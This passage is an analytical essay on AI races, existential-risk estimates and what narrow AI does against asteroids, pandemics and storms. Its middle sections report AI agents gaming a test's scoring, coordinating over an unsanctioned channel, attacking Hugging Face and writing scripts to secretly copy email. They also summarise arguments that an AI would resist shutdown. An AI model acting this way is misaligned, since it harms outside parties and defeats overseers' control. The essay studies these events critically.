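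In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the incentive to hurry as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

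The other important quantity is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams begin at full safety, and neither knows how able either team is. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point, a gain of 0.01. The cut also adds one point of disaster risk if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain is larger, so each team cuts. As safety falls, winning is worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss become equal at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

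With n teams in this position, the safety level is µ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Five teams with e = 1 end up at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows everyone's ability, and their formulas give these results for µ = 1:

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities unknown, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
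| Abilities unknown, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Abilities known, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Abilities known, e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a team that can see a rival close behind has a specific reason to cut corners. Laboratories publish test scores for their models, so the bottom two rows are probably closer to the real situation. The percentages depend on µ and are not forecasts. The risk in every row is lower if ability counts for much more than recklessness.

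This model does not include money. The teams could be firms, governments or religious sects, and the outcome depends only on how many there are, how much they dislike losing, and how far a team can get ahead by skipping precautions. The model gives good support to the claim that racing erodes safety, but none to the claim that growth causes the racing.

Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student draft, adds growth to a version of the race. Each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Racers eventually stop once they are rich enough, for the same reason that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner becomes more careful. In one case, a single planner with no rivals would stop at a 67% chance of survival, with consumption 55 times its starting level. Two closely matched racers would carry on until consumption was about a million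 times higher and the chance of survival was 25%. (The draft prints these chances as 0.67% and 0.25%, but its formula gives the larger figures.)

Post-growth writers could draw on Currie's result that a planner with no competitor still accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of consumption. On these assumptions, ending the race would remove a large part of the danger, but not the part that comes from valuing consumption so highly. However, the result depends heavily on one assumption about preferences, since a planner whose appetite for consumption faded faster would stop much sooner.

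### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the clearest recent example of competition weakening a safety commitment. In 2023 it committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

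The company gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

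Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. This is close to what the race model predicts. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

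The change was smaller than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the earlier policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also note that it kept its existing protections, but moved stronger security against theft by states from its own commitments to recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and both it and OpenAI halted parts of their work later that year.

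Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the pledge was that it expected a reckless rival, though it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The decision is still evidence for premise 3, and stronger evidence because the company presents safety as its purpose. But an outsider cannot tell whether a laboratory fears reckless rivals or wants their customers, since it would give the same explanation in either case.

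Competition can spread precautions too. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and lawmakers in several places based regulation on the frameworks. They worry that the same companies may now copy the retreat. Competition seems to favour safety measures that are cheap or good for a company's reputation, and to discourage those that would make the company stop.

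### Dangerous technology without markets

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for anyone who blames capitalism for dangerous technology. It had no capitalist markets, yet it tested a nuclear bomb in 1949 and later built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It was also careless. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

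A post-growth economist can answer that the Soviet Union was obsessed with growth. Its planners set output targets for almost everything, and its leaders promised to overtake the American economy. On this view, the case is evidence against blaming markets but not against blaming growth. But biological weapons took scientists and equipment away from useful output. Soviet leaders wanted them because they feared and distrusted the United States, and they would have had that motive in an economy of any size.

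Premise 1 could be stretched to cover this by counting military power as a kind of expansion. It would then be true of nearly every state in history and would no longer give any particular reason to object to GDP growth.

The founding of the AI laboratories looks like another counterexample, because the founders did not need a growth imperative to want to build advanced AI. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to understand and build general intelligence. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety.

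Later events are much better evidence for the post-growth side. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing, and Anthropic gave up its pledge. By contrast, the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build a friendly AI remained a small non-profit and never produced a leading system. Access to capital largely explains which of these organisations reached the frontier, although founders' motives explain why they were started.

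O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main laboratories into non-profits, but in Pueyo's scenario the firms that win are "technically, nonprofits", because they have no owners to pay. A non-profit that reinvests everything in expansion would be under the same pressure to grow as before. The proposal would therefore depend mostly on the collective ownership and social purpose that O'Neill and colleagues also ask for.

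### Rivalry in an economy that does not grow

If the United States and China both stopped growing but still distrusted each other, either could afford a large AI programme. The $720–740 billion that the four big companies plan to spend this year is a little over 2% of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion. A government in a steady-state economy could fund that much by cutting other spending. Limits on energy would make it harder, but armed forces tend to get priority when a resource is scarce.

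The programme would probably be slower than today's industry. Private investors would not put up hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting a return, and the chips that made modern AI possible came out of a huge consumer market for video games. Premises 1 and 2 therefore look right about the pace and scale of AI development and about which organisations do it, but they do not show that AI would not be built in a world without growth.

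It is much less clear that the slower programme would be safer. O'Neill and colleagues list reasons to expect lower risk in a post-growth economy, including a goal of sufficiency and a less intense race between companies. Most of these are features they specify for a well-run post-growth economy, which they compare with capitalism as it exists. A country could end growth and still have a military, government secrecy and hostile rivals.

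The race model gives some idea of the trade-off. When all racers know one another's ability, the chance of disaster is 67% both for five companies that only moderately dislike losing to one another (e = 0.5) and for two governments that each regard the other's success as a catastrophe (e = 1). Taking AI away from the market would reduce the number of racers, but the whole gain in safety could disappear if those that remained were more hostile. If the two governments could bring e down to 0.5, the risk would fall to 42%, whether or not their economies were growing.

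## How large a hazard AI itself is

AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe in three ways. People might lose control of a very capable system, someone might use AI to make another hazard worse, or a small group might use it to seize power permanently. These can overlap. For example, a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power might later lose control of the AI. But different things have to go wrong in each case, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

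### Loss of control

According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, in September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Such a situation could be brief and do little damage. It would become existential only if the system pursued something incompatible with people's survival or freedom, defeated their attempts to stop it, and never lost the power it gained.

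*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that this could happen. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A system with a badly specified goal would also have reasons to avoid being switched off and to seek more money and computers, even if nobody asked it to, because these would help it achieve its goal, whatever that was. If AI systems were also improving themselves quickly, people might discover the mistake only after the system could resist correction.

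Competition could also lead people to hand over control by choice, as Pueyo and *The Economics of p(doom)* both argue.

The step from lost control to the end of humanity gets less attention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation would not by itself cause extinction, so an AI that destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. An AI could also cause an existential catastrophe by leaving people alive but permanently powerless, but it would have to run its own power stations and chip factories or keep people working in them.

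### Misuse and permanent rule

Misuse does not require superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system designed to find medicines generated thousands of possible chemical weapons. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so the more serious worry is that AI will help someone engineer a pathogen. The resulting pandemic would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed nearly everyone despite vaccines and isolation, or caused a collapse from which humanity never recovered. Ord's 3.3% estimate for engineered pandemics already includes much of this risk, so adding a separate figure for AI misuse may count the same catastrophe twice.

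AI could make a tyranny more durable by replacing the people a ruler depends on. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can leak plans, but AI systems that did their jobs might obey. To become permanent, though, the regime would have to defeat or absorb every foreign rival, survive quarrels among its rulers and transfer power when its founders died. AI might help with the succession by continuing to enforce the founders' instructions.

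AI researchers seem to worry about the misuse of AI at least as much as about loss of control. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 70% were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. A similar share were as concerned about authoritarian regimes controlling their populations, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The answers cover harms of any size over the next thirty years, so they don't show which danger is most likely to be existential.

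### The estimates and what they ask

Ord's 2020 estimate of 10% covers existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, so it is mainly a figure for loss of control. Since he gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass people within the century, his numbers imply about a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone builds such a system. The 20% figure is the relevant one for comparing a world that builds superintelligence with one that doesn't.

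In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, tried to change one another's minds. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI specialists gave 3%. Months of argument did little to close this gap. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

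*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which included a broader question. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version and that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

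The latest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

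More recent figures cover shorter periods or smaller disasters. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports an estimate for the next decade from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about the next five years, assuming no further safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a much smaller event.

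| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
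| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction from AI within ten years | Over 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Reported in 2026 | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
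| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% |

The last three rows are not estimates of existential risk at all. One very expensive cyberattack would satisfy their definitions without killing anyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gives no probability. It judged in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a serious loss of control but were improving in some of the relevant ones. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely this outcome was.

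There are good reasons not to give the survey numbers much weight. In December 2024, the typical respondent thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the corresponding date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. In 2023, a separate group gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That was twice the median for AI causing the same outcome by any route, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely.

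The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25% for the December 2024 survey. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may partly reflect people's preference for round numbers, since a small change in opinion can move many answers from one to the other.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. This isn't independent support for the figure, because the models' training data probably included earlier surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

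People inside the laboratories know more about the newest systems, but they are not a neutral sample either. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former laboratory employees. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

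The estimates agree more closely on AI's share of the danger. In the Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%. AI accounts for roughly 40% of the superforecasters' total and half of the experts', compared with 60% of Ord's. These shares are rough because medians don't add up exactly. A reader who thinks Ord is far too pessimistic about AI may have similar reasons to lower Ord's estimate of the background risk. The case for or against building superintelligence depends on comparing these two risks, so it could stay much the same.

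### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

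Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have served mainly the same purpose.

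This attack is good evidence for one step in the argument about loss of control. Nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking another company, but doing so appeared useful for the goal they had. The attack also shows that many agents can coordinate while their developer believes they are separate. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

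But the agents were taking a hacking test, so their willingness to hack is less surprising than it would be in an office assistant. They were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the findings suggests a plan to gain lasting power. OpenAI also contained them. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether people could stop a much more capable system that had prepared for their response.

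One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Whether that is right depends partly on questions the first investigation could not settle. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training encouraged such behaviour and whether agents would go further in other circumstances. Developers may be able to correct the behaviour if a training error caused it, but more capable agents will probably do it too if it comes from rewarding success on hard tasks.

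### Other incidents and the companies' own ratings

Later disclosures suggest that the July incident was not a freak event. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

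Other developers' models have done similar things. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays a report that agents in an outside experiment probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI in October. The experimenters said the agents used a Google Gemini model.

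We can't tell from these incidents how often agents misbehave. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents complete without trouble, and a company can disclose only the incidents it finds. The delays at OpenAI suggest that others remain undiscovered.

In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models as low. The rating covers current models, so it is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which concerns the models of the next ten years. It is also the company's judgement of its own products. That month, however, the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

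In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This level rates what a model can do, whereas the "critical" label on the two incidents describes how serious they were. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved the Critical level for capabilities that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

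A model can therefore reach OpenAI's highest danger level without being able to end humanity. It could still add to existential risk indirectly. For example, if hackers used it to disrupt a country's missile-warning system, the government might believe a nuclear attack had begun.

### AI help in a biology laboratory

Some of the best direct evidence on biological misuse comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group.

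With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have lowered people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

The result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. It does not show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, or how much AI helps a trained biologist, who is already closer to being able to cause a disaster. Even a large improvement in these tasks would not show that AI could help someone cause extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to building a Lego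 model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model.

Nate Soares replies in the same article that a self-improving AI might run an automated laboratory by itself. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the work. Larsen's scenario is easier to imagine with present equipment, since scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run. But in their replies, neither explains how the system would overcome the practical failures that Xing describes, except by being much better at biology than people.

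### How much misbehaviour should change the estimates

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build superintelligence, a 50% chance that it would then act against them, a 50% chance that they could not stop it, and a 50% chance that the result would be permanent. Multiplying these gives an existential risk of 10%. If the events of 2026 lead this person to raise the chance that it would act against people from 50% to 75%, the risk rises to 15%.

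Suppose someone else agrees with all of this but puts the chance of being unable to stop the system at 1%. Their estimate rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The same evidence about AI's behaviour has raised both people's estimates by half, but they remain far apart because it has little bearing on their disagreement about whether the system could be stopped. This may help explain why forecasters can think a major AI accident is likely by 2050 and still consider extinction very unlikely.

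### The case for much lower estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise around a new model in a week, and regulators limit how quickly it can adopt one. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since a brilliant system can still have no access to a bank account or a weapon unless somebody grants it.

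In their view, a system that interpreted instructions in disastrous ways would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They would also add protections engineers use elsewhere, such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shutdown. They don't think safety should depend on getting an AI's goals exactly right.

Slow adoption gave no protection in the July incident, because the agents were still inside the company that made them when they attacked an outsider. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that staff at leading companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, so developers may give new models much autonomy long before hospitals do. But the incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, since it exposed failures of monitoring and isolation that better security might prevent.

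A sceptic can also point to clear weaknesses in current systems. The same paper notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. This argument is weaker than it would have been two years ago. The paper also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction and everyone survives, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Some earlier steps in the argument can be tested, though. People who worried about loss of control predicted that capable agents would break rules in pursuit of ordinary goals, and they have. The later claim that such agents could defeat all of humanity remains untested, and if extinction confirmed it, nobody would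 be left to observe the result.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three more arguments that are popular in the media. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased software and disinformation. They find little evidence of this. In California, for instance, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Even if warnings of extinction did distract people, they could still be true, so the argument is no reason to lower an estimate of the hazard.

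Another argument is that AI is dangerous only when people design it carelessly, misuse it or regulate it badly, so society should correct those failings and needn't devote much effort to scenarios about superintelligence. A post-growth economist might find this attractive because it blames institutions. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have only one chance to respond correctly, and that finding out which failings matter requires studying those scenarios.

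The third argument is that people will have many opportunities to intervene. They can decline to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, refuse to automate the whole economy, or switch it off. As long as the system needs people to generate electricity and make chips, it also has a reason to keep them alive. Swoboda and colleagues think opportunities to intervene are unreliable once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it.

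This reply assumes that superior intelligence would be enough to overcome nearly any practical obstacle. Longtermists who expect a protective superintelligence to stop every engineered pandemic make much the same assumption. If they doubt that a hostile system could get past human defences, they should also be less confident that a friendly one could protect people from every other threat.

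## What narrow AI does against particular hazards

How much a very capable AI system could do about a hazard depends on the practical obstacle to defending against it. Defence usually requires people to detect the threat, predict what it will do, design a response, produce it and deploy it. AI already helps with detection, prediction and design, where much of the work is finding patterns in data. There is much less evidence that it helps with production and deployment, which need factories, spacecraft, money and political agreement.

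### Asteroids

Astronomers find asteroids by photographing the same part of the sky repeatedly and looking for points of light that move. In April 2026 the Rubin Observatory in Chile announced more than 11,000 new asteroids from about six weeks of early observations, but only 33 were near-Earth objects. Near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres could devastate a region, and astronomers know of about 40% of them. The observatory expects its ten-year survey to raise that share to about 70%.

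Software made Rubin's discoveries possible, but it may not be AI in the usual sense. The University of Washington (2026), whose researchers built the detection program, says Rubin's unusual observing schedule required a completely new software design. The university and the observatory credit the discoveries to the large mirror, the camera and the new algorithms, and neither attributes them to machine learning.

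Machine learning has done well in smaller tests. In *Deep learning to improve the discovery of near-Earth asteroids* (2025), a program searched telescope images in which human scanners had flagged 317 detections. It found 80% of these and 697 others, but nobody had yet checked how many of the others were known asteroids, new asteroids or mistakes. *Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys* (2026) describes a program that found 50% more asteroids than conventional software in simulated images from the Euclid space telescope.

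Astronomers have to use other telescopes to check candidate near-Earth objects, so false candidates waste observing time. About 6,000 candidates appeared on the international confirmation list in 2024, and only about 55% proved to be near-Earth objects. In *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods*, Vereš, Cloete and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on candidates from 2019 to 2023 and tested them on those from 2024. Combined with a simple filter, the classifiers removed over 80% of the false candidates that the existing scoring rule had let through. This would have saved astronomers about 1,000 unnecessary checks in 2024. The method also rejected 5.5% of the real discoveries, but later observations recovered most of them, so the net loss was about 1%.

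Finding an asteroid is useful only if there is time to act. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues, 2026) used simulated near-Earth orbits, with their timing shifted so that each asteroid would hit Earth during Rubin's ten-year survey. In the simulation, Rubin found 79.7% of the impactors wider than 140 metres, but only 39.0% more than a year before impact. It found 26.8% of those between 20 and 50 metres, typically about three weeks before impact. The simulation somewhat understates warning times because every asteroid had to hit within the ten years.

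Rubin mostly missed the larger impactors because it did not return to the same patch of sky often enough. Its software normally needs two sightings a night on three nights within 15 days. Better software might need fewer sightings, but a second telescope that scanned the sky more often would supply the missing data.

Asteroid deflection has succeeded in one real test, NASA's DART mission. The spacecraft, which steered itself for the last few hours, hit the 151-metre asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by 33 minutes. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the European probe Hera has found a crater spanning the asteroid's entire width. Hera also found that Dimorphos is tumbling and that hundreds of boulders are orbiting nearby. Engineers will need such details to predict how another asteroid would respond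 to an impact.

DART also changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second, according to *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026). The change was small because the larger asteroid has nearly 200 times the mass of Dimorphos. The same push on Dimorphos alone would have changed its speed by roughly 2 millimetres per second. A push along an asteroid's path also alters its orbital period, so the displacement builds up at about three times the change in speed. On that rough estimate, one DART impact would take about thirty years to move an asteroid with the mass of Dimorphos by the radius of the Earth. With ten years' warning, it would take three or four impacts.

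DART's lead scientist, Nancy Chabot, said in 2026 that no such spacecraft is ready to go (IBTimes UK, *NASA Officer Says City Killing-Sized Asteroids Can Hit Anytime*). Preparing and flying a mission "eats up a decade of time pretty fast", an official told Michigan Public (2024) after a planning exercise. Participants also doubted that governments would pay even for a closer look at a threatening asteroid before being sure of the danger.

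Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 two days after it had passed Earth, and the estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to 3.2% before further observations ruled one out. A planetary scientist quoted in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* (2025) called a mission to stop it "not infeasible", but the mission would have left no room for error. Better detection software would not have provided the spacecraft for it. YR4 could have destroyed a city at most. Astronomers have already catalogued most kilometre-wide asteroids, so AI mainly adds protection from regional disasters rather than from extinction.

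### Pandemics

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows that design may account for little of the delay in getting a vaccine to people. Scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, the company settled on a vaccine design two days later, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Design took two of those 342 days, while production and trials took most of the rest. Distribution was slower still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

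This was an unusually easy design problem, because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI could save much more time with an unfamiliar virus. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence, and its public database holds over 200 million predicted structures. Researchers can use a predicted shape to choose which part of a virus to target while they wait for laboratory measurements.

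Programs can also design antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can block it. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported testing its Chai-2 model on 52 target proteins, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, compared with under 0.1% for earlier computational methods, and half the targets had at least one design that attached. These are the company's own figures. To be useful as a treatment, an antibody must also block the virus, be safe in people and be cheap enough to make. One early Covid antibody treatment used 700 milligrams per patient, 7,000 times as much material as a 100-microgram dose of Moderna's vaccine.

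The best recent result in prediction comes from VaxSeer, a system built by MIT researchers to predict which flu strains will spread and how well each candidate vaccine would match them. The World Health Organization makes this choice of vaccine strains twice a year, months before the flu season begins. In a 2025 paper, the researchers tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons, using only the data available at the time. Its choices for the H3N2 subtype matched the circulating viruses better than the WHO's in nine of the ten seasons, and its choices for H1N1 equalled or beat the WHO's in six. The researchers scored the match from laboratory data and did not count illnesses prevented. VaxSeer also relied on decades of flu records, and no such records would exist for a newly engineered virus.

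The evidence is weakest for detection. Laboratories can sequence genetic material from sewage or travellers, and software can search it for unfamiliar organisms. But no public measurement seems to show that AI catches a new pathogen earlier than existing methods. The Canadian company BlueDot's software flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but ProMED, an email service run by human experts, had reported them the day before. Sampling is a more basic limit, because no program can find a virus in a city where nobody is collecting samples.

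A vaccine may also arrive after people have stopped wanting it. In June 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine built around a protein particle that scientists had designed on a computer. By then most Koreans had already received other vaccines, and the manufacturer suspended production within months.

### Hurricanes, climate extremes and volcanic eruptions

Weather forecasting is the most convincing example of narrow AI in daily use, even though a hurricane can't end humanity, because forecasters can check every prediction within days. Conventional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes.

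The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models operationally in June 2025. That season, the researcher Brian McNoldy compared forecasts for 13 Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model misplaced the storm's centre by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). The figures were preliminary and left out the stronger European model. But a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center analysed the whole season and found that DeepMind's model beat all the other computer models on both track and intensity (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

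A DeepMind paper in *Nature* in August 2026 estimated that its model improved hurricane forecasts by about a day. The model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In October the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. Human forecasters still combine several models, partly because any one model's prediction can change sharply between runs. They also can't tell why an AI model is right or wrong, two hurricane experts told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

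About three days before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in 2025, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would intensify rapidly. People had time to leave the coast, but not to rebuild their houses to withstand winds of 185 miles an hour. Sturdy buildings, shelters and transport remain the bottleneck. But forecasts can reach many people cheaply. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide when to plant.

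AI models that learn from historical weather are likely to struggle with the extreme events that matter most for survival. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data. The model then failed to forecast Category 5 storms, consistently underestimating their strength. It did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, because it could apply what it had learned from storms in other oceans. The years of reduced sunlight after an enormous eruption would have no close equivalent in the modern record, so physics-based models would probably be safer to rely on.

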